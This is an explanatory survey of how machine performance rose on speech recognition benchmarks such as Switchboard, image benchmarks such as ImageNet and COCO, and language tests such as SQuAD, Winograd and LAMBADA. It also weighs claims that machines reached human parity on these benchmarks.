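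Lippmann describes an experiment by Mitch Weintraub in which volunteers held spontaneous conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings, so speaking style accounted for almost half of the errors on the conversations.

NIST's next series of evaluations began in 2002 and covered broadcast news, telephone calls and meetings, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists only English meetings from 2005 to the last round in 2009. To measure later progress on telephone speech, researchers kept reusing old tests, especially one from 2000.

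### What deep networks replaced

Until about 2011, the standard recogniser combined a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures. It worked as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into slices of about 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and describes the sound of each slice with a short list of numbers.
2. A dictionary breaks each word into basic sounds, and each sound into a few stages, or states. The hidden Markov model gives the probability of staying in a state or moving to the next one. The states are hidden because the recogniser can observe only the sound.
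3. For each state, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves) estimates how likely that state is to produce the numbers observed.
4. A language model estimates how likely each word is after the previous two or three.
5. The recogniser searches for the word sequence with the highest value of P(sound | words) × P(words).

The last step explains how a system can tell "two" from "too". They sound the same, so the first factor is equal for both, but "too" is much more likely in "I ate ___ much".

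A speech sound changes with the sounds next to it, so large systems had separate states for thousands of combinations. Each state needed enough recordings to fit its own curves.

Deep networks first replaced only the Gaussian mixtures in step 3. The network takes several neighbouring slices, 11 in one IBM system, and estimates the probability of every state given the sound. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the recogniser divides by how common each state is:

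P(sound | state) is proportional to P(state | sound) / P(state)

Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.3 and state B 0.4, and that A makes up 3% of all speech and B 20%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of speech gives 10 for A and 2 for B, so A fits the sound better even though B is more probable overall.

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) compared the two methods on the Fisher portion of NIST's 2003 telephone test, which consists of calls between strangers. The error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of about a third. The team used just over 300 hours of training recordings and up to nine hidden layers, according to a follow-up paper, *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011).

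Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, suggest that neural networks have an advantage over Gaussian systems partly because all states share a network's layers, so each state needs less data of its own. IBM's Gaussian systems had stopped improving at around 10,000 states, while its networks did best with 32,000.

### The Switchboard series

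Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls between strangers about assigned topics. NIST's 2000 test has one part from Switchboard and another from CallHome, a collection of calls to friends and family. Saon and colleagues collected the older figures below from earlier papers.

| Year | System | Word error rate | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | early Switchboard calls |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | NIST's 2000 test |
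| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | NIST's 2004 test |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep network | 18.5% | Fisher calls in NIST's 2003 test |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | Switchboard part of the 2000 test |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | same |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | same |
| 2016, revised 2017 | Microsoft | 5.8% | same |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | same |
| by 2022 | IBM | 4.3% | same |

The first deep network in this table should be compared with the similarly simple system that had a 27.4% error rate. It looks worse than IBM's 2004 system, but Microsoft tested it on different calls, and it made a single pass through each recording without adapting to the speaker. IBM's system was the winning entry in a competition and used far more elaborate methods.

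The mix of test sets also exaggerates later progress. The fall from 15.2% in 2004 to 5.5% in 2017 is a relative reduction of almost two thirds. But Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, also ran their new system on what appears to be the 2004 test. It scored 8.0%, or 7.7% after they fixed an inconsistency in how the transcripts spelled abbreviations such as "T. V.". On the same calls, IBM roughly halved its error rate in 13 years. This table cannot establish whether progress became faster after 2011.

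Replacing Gaussian mixtures was only the first of several changes. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, give enough detail to trace where Microsoft's later gains came from:

| Version of Microsoft's system | Word error rate, Switchboard part |
|---|---|
| One network trained on 300 hours of calls | 10.0% |
| The same network trained on 2,000 hours | 8.6% |
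| With neural networks added to the language model | 6.6% |
| With many different networks combined | 5.8% |

A better language model reduced errors the most, by 23%. More training data reduced them by 14%, and combining networks reduced them by 12%.

### How accurate are people?

For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. The number appears in Lippmann's paper, which describes how linguists checked more than 14,000 transcribed words by listening repeatedly and voting on difficult passages. But the paper's only source for the number is a "personal communication", and Xiong and colleagues could not trace it further.

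To measure human error rates, Microsoft's researchers added the 2000 test, without comment, to the recordings that Microsoft already sent every week to a commercial transcription company. One person transcribed each segment and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. On this basis Microsoft announced human parity, meaning that the system's score equalled that of people on the same test.

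The system's lead over human transcribers on Switchboard is about 21 words out of 21,400. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, found no statistically significant difference between them, so the data support the claim that the system matched these transcribers, but not that it beat them.

IBM's team doubted the figures for human error rates and hired transcribers who had done well on earlier projects. Three of them worked independently, listening to each recording several times, and a senior colleague checked their transcripts.

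| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues compared their system with transcriber 2, the most accurate of three, and concluded that machines had not reached parity. This is convincing for CallHome, where even the least accurate transcriber made far fewer errors than the system. On Switchboard, the conclusion depends on which transcriber is used, since the system did slightly better than transcriber 1. Choosing the most accurate transcriber after seeing the scores also favours the humans.

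The big disagreement over CallHome is probably due to how much context the transcribers had. Stolcke and Droppo report that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, whereas Microsoft's heard short separate segments, as its system did. Context helps a lot when friends mention people and events a stranger doesn't know. IBM's best transcriber also left out far fewer words.

How closely human transcribers agree also depends on how carefully they work. On NIST's 2003 test, very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. A claim of human parity therefore needs to specify how carefully the people worked. Microsoft chose ordinary professional work as its standard, which is reasonable for deciding whether software can replace a transcription service, but people can transcribe more accurately than that.

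People and Microsoft's system made surprisingly similar kinds of errors, mostly on short words such as "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the system often confused "uh", which speakers use to show they want to continue, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to tell the speaker to go on. Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a human had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

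By 2022 there was stronger evidence that machines could transcribe Switchboard more accurately than people. Faria and colleagues bought transcripts of the test from commercial services and scored all the human and machine transcripts against corrected references, using revised rules. The two most accurate human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, while IBM's research system had 2.3%. The linguist who corrected the references could consult the human transcripts but no machine output, so any bias from the corrections should have favoured people.

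### Two forecasts

In 2012 the speech researcher Roger K. Moore argued that progress was slowing. According to Grace, he thought error rates for conversational speech were approaching a lower limit of 20% to 50%.

Moore's range was already out of date for Switchboard, where Cambridge had reached 19.3% in 2000. It fit CallHome better. Saon and colleagues' 2015 list of early deep-network systems includes CallHome error rates between 19% and 26%, but IBM reached 14.1% that year and 10.3% two years later. The range held longest for very difficult recordings. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) cites error rates of 46% to 73% for dinner-party conversations. The methods and recordings Moore had in mind may have reached a plateau, but it was not a general limit on recognising conversation.

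IBM's forecast was more accurate. In 2015, Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. Machines did so in about a year by Microsoft's measurement of human accuracy, and in at most seven years by IBM's stricter one, since the 4.3% error rate published by 2022 is lower than that of any of IBM's three transcribers. That rate is still slightly above 4%, the estimate of human error IBM used when it made the forecast.

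The forecast was less accurate about how this would happen. IBM thought it would most likely take several orders of magnitude more training data. Moore had earlier published data on the relationship between training data and error rates, and Grace notes that extending his curves for broadcast news gives zero errors only after 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings. Yet the Microsoft and IBM systems of 2016 and 2017 were trained on about 2,000 hours of calls, roughly as much as IBM's 2015 system. Extrapolating from data alone assumes that methods stay the same, but they improved quickly.

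### Familiar speakers, call centres and accents

In the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, 36 of the 40 speakers also appear in the usual training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. Saon and colleagues argued in 2017 that this overlap made systems look better than they were, because networks are good at memorising how particular people talk.

Stolcke and Droppo checked whether training on a speaker's voice lowered the error rate of Microsoft's system. The system's average error rate was 7.5% on the four speakers who were not in its training data and 5.9% on the others. Human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed almost the same gap, with 7.7% and 6.0%. The four speakers were apparently just harder to understand, though four people are too few to rule out a moderate effect from training.

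Repeated use of the test is another concern. Faria and colleagues quote an admission, in the paper reporting the 4.3% record, that its settings had been "optimized on" the test set. IBM also ran its 2017 system on four NIST telephone test sets that nobody had used in more than a decade, which provides a partial check. The system's error rates were 7.1% to 8.3% on those sets, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard. Some of the difference may be due to harder calls in the NIST sets.

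Commercial systems did much worse on ordinary business calls. Szymański and colleagues tested three of them on 50 call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications:

| System | Call centre | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 15.9% |

The best published research results at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, so these products made roughly twice as many errors even on the public tests. This was partly because researchers usually gave their systems recordings already cut into segments of speech, while the products had to find the speech in whole files. Research systems also had language models tuned to this type of conversation. The call-centre error rates, averaged over the three systems, were highest for bookings (21%) and telecommunications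 (20%), probably because those calls contain many dates, places and names. Szymański and colleagues could not release the recordings or name the products for legal reasons, so nobody else can repeat the test.

Accents remained a problem in much newer systems. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, it compared the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent with that for the accent with the highest average error rate. The gap averaged 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the set, and narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. In one of them, it had widened again by the latest release.

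Newer systems were sometimes much worse. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, from Uganda, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with the system released just before it in the comparison, a version of OpenAI's Whisper. However, MMS was not a successor to Whisper, and Meta had designed it to cover more than a thousand languages. The comparison is also weak in places. In the one set of unscripted speech, a single recording by one of the researchers represents the standard accent.

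The developers' choice of benchmarks may help explain why the gaps persist. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the technical reports on these systems, and only 12 considered a range of accents at all. A developer who tests mainly on standard American English may unknowingly release a new model that has become much worse for other speakers.

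## Image classification and object detection on shared test sets

Most of the record of how well computers recognise objects in photographs comes from three shared tests. PASCAL VOC ran from 2005 to 2012, the ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and COCO appeared in 2014. On ImageNet, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25% in seven years, dropping below a human error rate of 5.1% that was based on one person's results.

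### Scoring labels and boxes

Image classification means naming what a picture contains. Object detection also means drawing a box around each object, so a photograph of three dogs needs one label for classification but three boxes for detection.

To score a box, the software compares it with one that a person drew:

overlap = area the two boxes share / total area they cover together

PASCAL VOC accepts a predicted box if its overlap with the true box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is above 0.5. For example, if both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one is 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low, they share 8,100 pixels and together cover 11,900, so the overlap is 0.68. If a detector draws two boxes around one dog, the second counts as a false detection.

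Detectors attach a confidence to every box. Including less certain boxes finds more objects but adds more false finds, and average precision sums up this trade-off on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the test photographs contain four dogs and a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence rank | What the box contains | Correct boxes so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first dog | 1 of 1 | 100% |
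| 2 | second dog | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 3 | first dog again | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 4 | third dog | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 5 | a cat | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Average precision takes the precision each time the detector finds a dog, counts zero for the dog the detector misses, and averages the four numbers: (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4, or about 69. Without the duplicate box, the score would be 75. The cat doesn't lower the score because it comes after the last dog the detector found. Benchmarks repeat this for every kind of object and average the results.

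### PASCAL VOC and hand-designed features

*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes a yearly contest that began in 2005 and became the accepted benchmark for object detection. Later editions of the contest covered 20 classes, including people, cats, buses and potted plants, in photographs from Flickr.

Up to 2008, the organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge released entirely new photographs each year, so a higher score could just mean that the test set was easier. From 2009 they kept the old photographs and added to them, so every later entry also made predictions for the 2009 test images. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues scored all entries from 2009 to 2012 on those images. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of better methods, because the number of training images grew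 from 7,054 to 11,540 over those years.

Entrants relied on hand-designed features. Their software typically described each small patch of an image by the directions in which brightness changed, because edges change less than raw pixel values when the lighting changes. The standard classification method matched each patch to an entry in a vocabulary of typical patches, counted how often each entry appeared in an image, and trained a classifier on the counts.

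The leading detection method was the deformable part model, from a group led by Pedro Felzenszwalb. It had a coarse template for the whole object and finer templates for its parts, such as the wheels and windows of a car. The parts could shift a little relative to the whole, which let one model fit cars of different shapes. The detector slid the templates over every position in the image at many sizes and kept the places that matched best. The model learned its templates in training, but people had designed the edge features that the templates matched.

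Detection was much harder than classification. Averaged over the 20 classes, the winning scores in 2012 were about 82 for classification and 41 for detection. For chairs, they were 75 and 17. The leading detectors still scored close to zero on the smallest birds, chairs and tables.

Ross Girshick, who helped develop the deformable part model, later called progress in 2010–2012 slow, with "small gains obtained by building ensemble systems" and by varying methods that already worked. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) quotes him and describes a plateau after 2010. But Everingham and colleagues found that the best detection scores on the 2009 test images kept rising gradually for most classes, though less strongly than the classification scores, which suggests that progress slowed but did not stop.

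Some evidence suggests that hand-designed features were close to their limit. EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a collection of benchmark results from a digital rights group, lists a 2014 method built on such features with a score of 40.6 on the 2011 detection test. The organisers added no detection images between 2011 and 2012, so this score can be compared with the 2012 winner's, which was about the same.

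Combining systems still improved results. Everingham and colleagues built a classifier that weighed the outputs of all the 2012 classification entries. It beat the best single entry in 17 of the 20 classes, and its average gain across all 20 was 3.6 points. The entries evidently made different mistakes, so a team could gain points merely by combining existing methods.

### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

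The ImageNet contest was far larger, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Marking every object in so many images would have cost too much, so each image has only one official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a photograph that shows a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". Nothing in the photograph indicates which of the two is the official label, so the rules allow five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

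The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and most of the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |
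| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% |

Luck explains very little of this, because the test set has 100,000 images and the winners' margins of error from 2012 to 2014 were below half a point. The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first two steps are slightly less certain than the later ones.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton developed AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The runner-up in 2012, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's error rate was 37% lower than the runner-up's, or 42% lower in a version that used extra training images, so the usual description of the error as "almost halved" slightly overstates the drop.

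AlexNet learned its features directly from pixel colour values. It is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of adjustable weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches. The first layers learn to detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers learn to detect textures, parts and whole objects. Because the same filters are used across the whole image, a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can also detect it in another.

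Convolutional networks already existed, but AlexNet was very large for its time, with 60 million adjustable weights trained on GPUs. To stop the network from memorising the training pictures, the team used dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any particular combination of them. Researchers later measured how much less computing newer networks need to match AlexNet's accuracy.

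Other teams quickly switched to convolutional networks, which made up most entries in 2013. That year 24 teams took part, more than in the first three contests combined, and 36 took part in 2014. Some of the rapid progress after 2012 may therefore be due to more people working on the problem.

Much of the later improvement came from depth. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights, GoogLeNet 22 and ResNet 152. More layers let a network build complex features in smaller steps, but beyond a certain depth, ordinary networks became harder to train and did worse even on their training images. ResNet addressed this by adding the input of each small group of layers back to its output:

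output = input + learned change

A group with nothing useful to contribute can leave the change near zero and pass its input on, so extra layers do less harm.

AlexNet cut error by the most percentage points (9.4), but GoogLeNet and ResNet both made larger relative reductions. ImageNet has only two results from before AlexNet, so there is little evidence for judging how far 2012 departed from the earlier trend.

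### Where the 5.1% human error rate comes from

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* tentatively described its result as the first published to surpass humans on ImageNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which came later that year. Both sources compare machine performance with human results from an experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues.

In the experiment, two people chose up to five labels per image from a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures.

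| | Practice images | Test images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Annotator 2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The 5.1% is the first annotator's error rate. Measured against the second annotator, machines had already passed human performance by 2013. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category on the list, a problem that more practice would reduce. Nobody knows how low the error rate would go with more practice or with a dozen different people.

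Even as a measure of one person, the figure has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, because it is based on 1,500 images. A system with 4.5% or 5.5% error is therefore not clearly better or worse than this annotator, but ResNet's 3.57% is outside that range.

The person and the machine also made different kinds of errors. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% came from confusing similar categories, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog in the dataset, and 24% from overlooking a category. GoogLeNet did better on dogs, but about a fifth of its errors involved very small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, which caused none of the annotator's errors. It also did poorly on filtered photos, drawings and toys. Much of the human error rate therefore reflects how well the annotator knew dog breeds and the category list. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that its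 result does not mean machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

Another comparison from the experiment combines the two annotators' answers, which favours people too much because two people with five guesses each have up to ten between them. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

### Detection after 2012, and the change to COCO

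Detection improved sharply two years after classification. In 2014 Girshick and colleagues introduced R-CNN, which works in three steps:

1. A separate program groups neighbouring areas that look alike and proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object.
2. A convolutional network trained on ImageNet turns the contents of each box into a list of features.
3. A classifier for each kind of object uses those features to score the box.

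On PASCAL VOC's 2007 test images, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 58.5%, compared with 33.7% for the latest deformable part model. Part of the gain came from more training data, since R-CNN's network was pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs.

Results from the ImageNet detection contest can be used to roughly separate the effect of better methods from that of more training data. The winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, and the organisers enlarged the training set over the same period. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 winner's method gained 3.7 points when its developers retrained it on the larger set, and that the same team's improved method added another 5.8. They estimate that each source of extra data added only one to four points, so most of the 21-point rise came from better methods.

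R-CNN took 14 seconds per image even on a GPU, because it ran the network separately on every box. Fast R-CNN processed the whole image once and reused the result for all the boxes, which made it more than 200 times faster. Faster R-CNN also used the network to propose the boxes. YOLO, also from 2015, skipped the proposal step and predicted all boxes in a single pass. It processed 45 images a second but was less accurate, particularly on small objects.

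By then researchers were moving to COCO, a collection of more than 328,000 images with 2.5 million outlined objects. COCO's main score is the mean of the average precision at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. The misplaced box in the earlier example, with an overlap of 0.68, is correct under PASCAL VOC's rule but passes at only four of COCO's ten thresholds.

The table gives scores for the milestone detectors described by Zou and colleagues:

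| Year | Detector | PASCAL VOC 2007 | COCO, overlap of 0.5 | COCO, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 2014 | Deformable part model | 33.7 | – | – |
| 2014 | R-CNN | 58.5 | – | – |
| 2015 | Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | – | – |
| 2015 | Faster R-CNN | 73.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 |
| 2015 | SSD | 76.8 | 46.5 | 26.8 |
| 2017 | Feature Pyramid Networks | – | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| 2017 | RetinaNet | – | 59.1 | 39.1 |

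Faster R-CNN's mean average precision was 73.2% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 21.9% on COCO. About 30 points of that drop remain when COCO is scored by PASCAL's rule, which counts a detection as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, so they come from COCO's harder pictures and larger number of categories. The other 21 points come from COCO's stricter scoring, which averages results over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Detection was improving quickly in 2015, so joining the two benchmarks' curves would wrongly show a collapse that year.

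Feature Pyramid Networks combine fine and coarse features to find objects of different sizes, and RetinaNet concentrates its training on difficult examples. The two methods, shown in the last two rows, are tied at an overlap of 0.5, but RetinaNet leads by almost three points on the stricter score, which also takes tighter boxes into account.

These are individual detectors, and entries to COCO's yearly contests often scored higher by combining several networks. By 2023, detectors that used transformers had raised the best score to about 66.

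### Label errors near the ceiling

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the test sets. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images and judged about five labels (0.3%) to be wrong. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.8%. At 0.3%, wrong labels would account for roughly a seventh of the 2017 winner's 2.25% error, which leaves room for real improvement.

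Ambiguous pictures are a bigger problem than wrong labels. The first annotator missed 12 images because they showed many different objects, usually more than five from the list, with little sign of which one the label meant. Together with the five wrong labels, these images make up about 1.1% of the sample, and even a careful human failed on them for reasons that have little to do with recognising objects. If the whole test set is similar, about half of the 2017 winner's errors could be of this kind. A system can still reduce these errors without getting better at vision, by learning which object the labellers tend to pick.

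Low error rates on the old test images can also make models look more accurate than they are. When Recht and colleagues tested models on their new test set, accuracy dropped by far more than the differences between the last few ImageNet winners.

In detection, the imprecision of hand-drawn boxes limits the score. Russakovsky and colleagues put the average human error at about 5 pixels in each dimension. For an object 50 pixels square, shifting the box 5 pixels right and 5 down reduces the overlap to 0.68, so a box drawn by a second careful person could fail most of COCO's thresholds. A score of 100 is therefore probably unattainable, especially for small objects.

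### Vision in 2026

Research has moved away from fixed lists of categories. In *Towards Open World Detection*, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) describe detectors meant to find any object in a scene, including kinds absent from the training data, and expect the separate tasks of computer vision to merge. General-purpose language models now also take images as input, and researchers test them by asking questions about pictures.

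*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of which include an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%.

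The AI model Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, although it was also one of the models tested. A second AI judge attributed almost the same share of errors, 72%, to visual perception. Some concentration of errors in visual perception is expected, since 58% of the questions include an image.

More reasoning helped Google's Gemini 4 Carbon much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. This suggests that the model often misreads the picture and that more reasoning does not correct the error.

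The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the set is not a fair sample of everyday vision. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the full set. But the visual questions were the easiest for people and the hardest for the models.

Other recent tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems. The models in that test are older than most in *Humanity's First Exam*, so newer ones may do better. A test with a single label per photograph, such as ImageNet, would never have revealed the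 weakness.

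## Language understanding tests that moved little before 2018

In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that, for most language and vision tasks, the best software levels off well below human ability and then improves extremely slowly. In an email that Grace quotes, he describes the usual pattern, in which a trivial rule sets a fairly high baseline. For example, matching a pronoun to the nearest earlier candidate works about 75% to 80% of the time. Moderate work then gives a notable improvement, large amounts of data and statistics add a little more, and after that progress nearly stops.

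Davis's other example was information extraction, or pulling facts such as the place and strength of an earthquake out of news stories. In 1979 the program FRUMP got about 40% of such facts right, and systems some 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. That is a gain of about 0.7 points a year, but Davis warned that the two figures are not comparable. FRUMP was one graduate student's demonstration and would probably have scored lower on the later tests, so the real improvement may have been larger. He also said he did not systematically track the numbers.

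### Parsing and textual entailment

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "She saw the man with the telescope", a parser must decide whether "with the telescope" describes how she saw the man or which man she saw. Grace lists reported accuracies of 60% to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008. The textbook that supplied the last three figures warns that they are not directly comparable and that researchers may have tuned their parsers to a few collections of text. Taken at face value, the figures show the error rate falling from 10% in 1992 to 6.8% in 2008, a relative reduction of about a third.

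In textual entailment, a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. "An animal is outdoors" follows from "A dog is running in the park", but not the other way round. Yearly contests began in 2005. The best systems scored about 60% that year, 75% in 2006, 80% in 2007 and 75% in 2008. Guessing would give 50%. Each contest used new sentence pairs, so the drop in 2008 does not show that systems got worse.

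Those contests supplied only a few hundred training pairs each. In 2015 researchers at Stanford University released a set of 570,000 pairs, and the best accuracy on it rose from 78% to about 88% by 2017. Some of that gain came from flaws in the data. A simple program that saw only the second sentence of each pair could choose the right answer out of three 67% of the time, because the people paid to write the sentences had left clues. For instance, they often used words like "nobody" when they wanted a contradiction.

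### SQuAD rose quickly

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), from 2016, has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text in the article. The main score, F1, measures the overlap in words between the system's answer and a person's. If the right answer is "John Elway" and the system gives "quarterback John Elway", 2/3 of the system's words are correct and it has found all the words in the right answer. F1 combines these fractions, 2/3 and 1, into 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), or 80%.

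According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the best F1 score on SQuAD rose from 67.8 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.2 in September 2018. This was a month before Google released BERT, the pretrained system that soon dominated such tests, so SQuAD does not fit Davis's pattern of a plateau far below human performance.

However, the systems that made these gains had apparently learned to find a sentence worded like the question, without checking that it was about the same thing. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage, and average F1 across 16 published systems fell from 75 to 36. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, one system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

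### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the challenge's best-known item, the program must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

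The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both versions, so it has exactly a 50% chance of being right. The nearest-candidate rule works 75% to 80% of the time in ordinary text, but on this test it would be right only half the time on average.

Davis wrote most of the Winograd Schema Challenge items himself, at about three pairs an hour. They were hard to write, so the standard test set has only 273 sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that people scored 92% on a large part of that set.

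The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016 and offered a $25,000 prize for a system that scored at least 90% in both rounds. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* describes a first round of 60 ambiguous pronouns, taken mostly from existing books and articles. Six systems from four teams entered. The best official score was 48.3%, though two entries reached 58.3% after the organisers corrected punctuation in the question files. Random answers would have scored 44%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*.

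A score of 58.3% means 35 right answers, while guessing would get about 26 on average. A single entry that guessed every answer would do that well about one time in fifty, and the best of six such entries would do so more often. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people gave the intended answer 91% of the time on a larger pool of material. The organisers then picked the problems on which people agreed most reliably.

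Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas, so it never took place. The organisers offered another contest in 2018, but the sponsor, Nuance Communications, has since withdrawn its support and the prize, according to the organisation Commonsense Reasoning. The 2016 result is good evidence that the problem was hard for those four teams, but they were a small part of the field. Most of the teams had given their programs only the specific knowledge needed for the practice examples.

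### LAMBADA was built from failures

In LAMBADA, a 2016 test, a model must predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, musicians strike up a lively jig, people dance in circles, and the narrator's feet start tapping. The final sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved ___", and the answer is "dancing".

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, selected the passages as follows:

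1. They ran four simple language models and dropped any passage where one of these gave the right word a probability of at least 0.00175, or about 1 in 570.
2. Two people in turn had to guess the word exactly after reading the whole passage.
3. Up to ten other people saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each. If anyone got the word, the passage was out.

Only about one in 25 of the passages that people saw passed the filter. The systems the team tested on these passages scored between 0% and 0.1%, below the 7.3% achieved by picking a random capitalised word from the passage. One of these systems scored 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels.

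These near-zero scores result mostly from step 1. A model's top guess nearly always has a probability far above 1 in 570, so the filter removed almost everything that those four models, and others like them, could get right. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard language models "are bound to fail on it by design".

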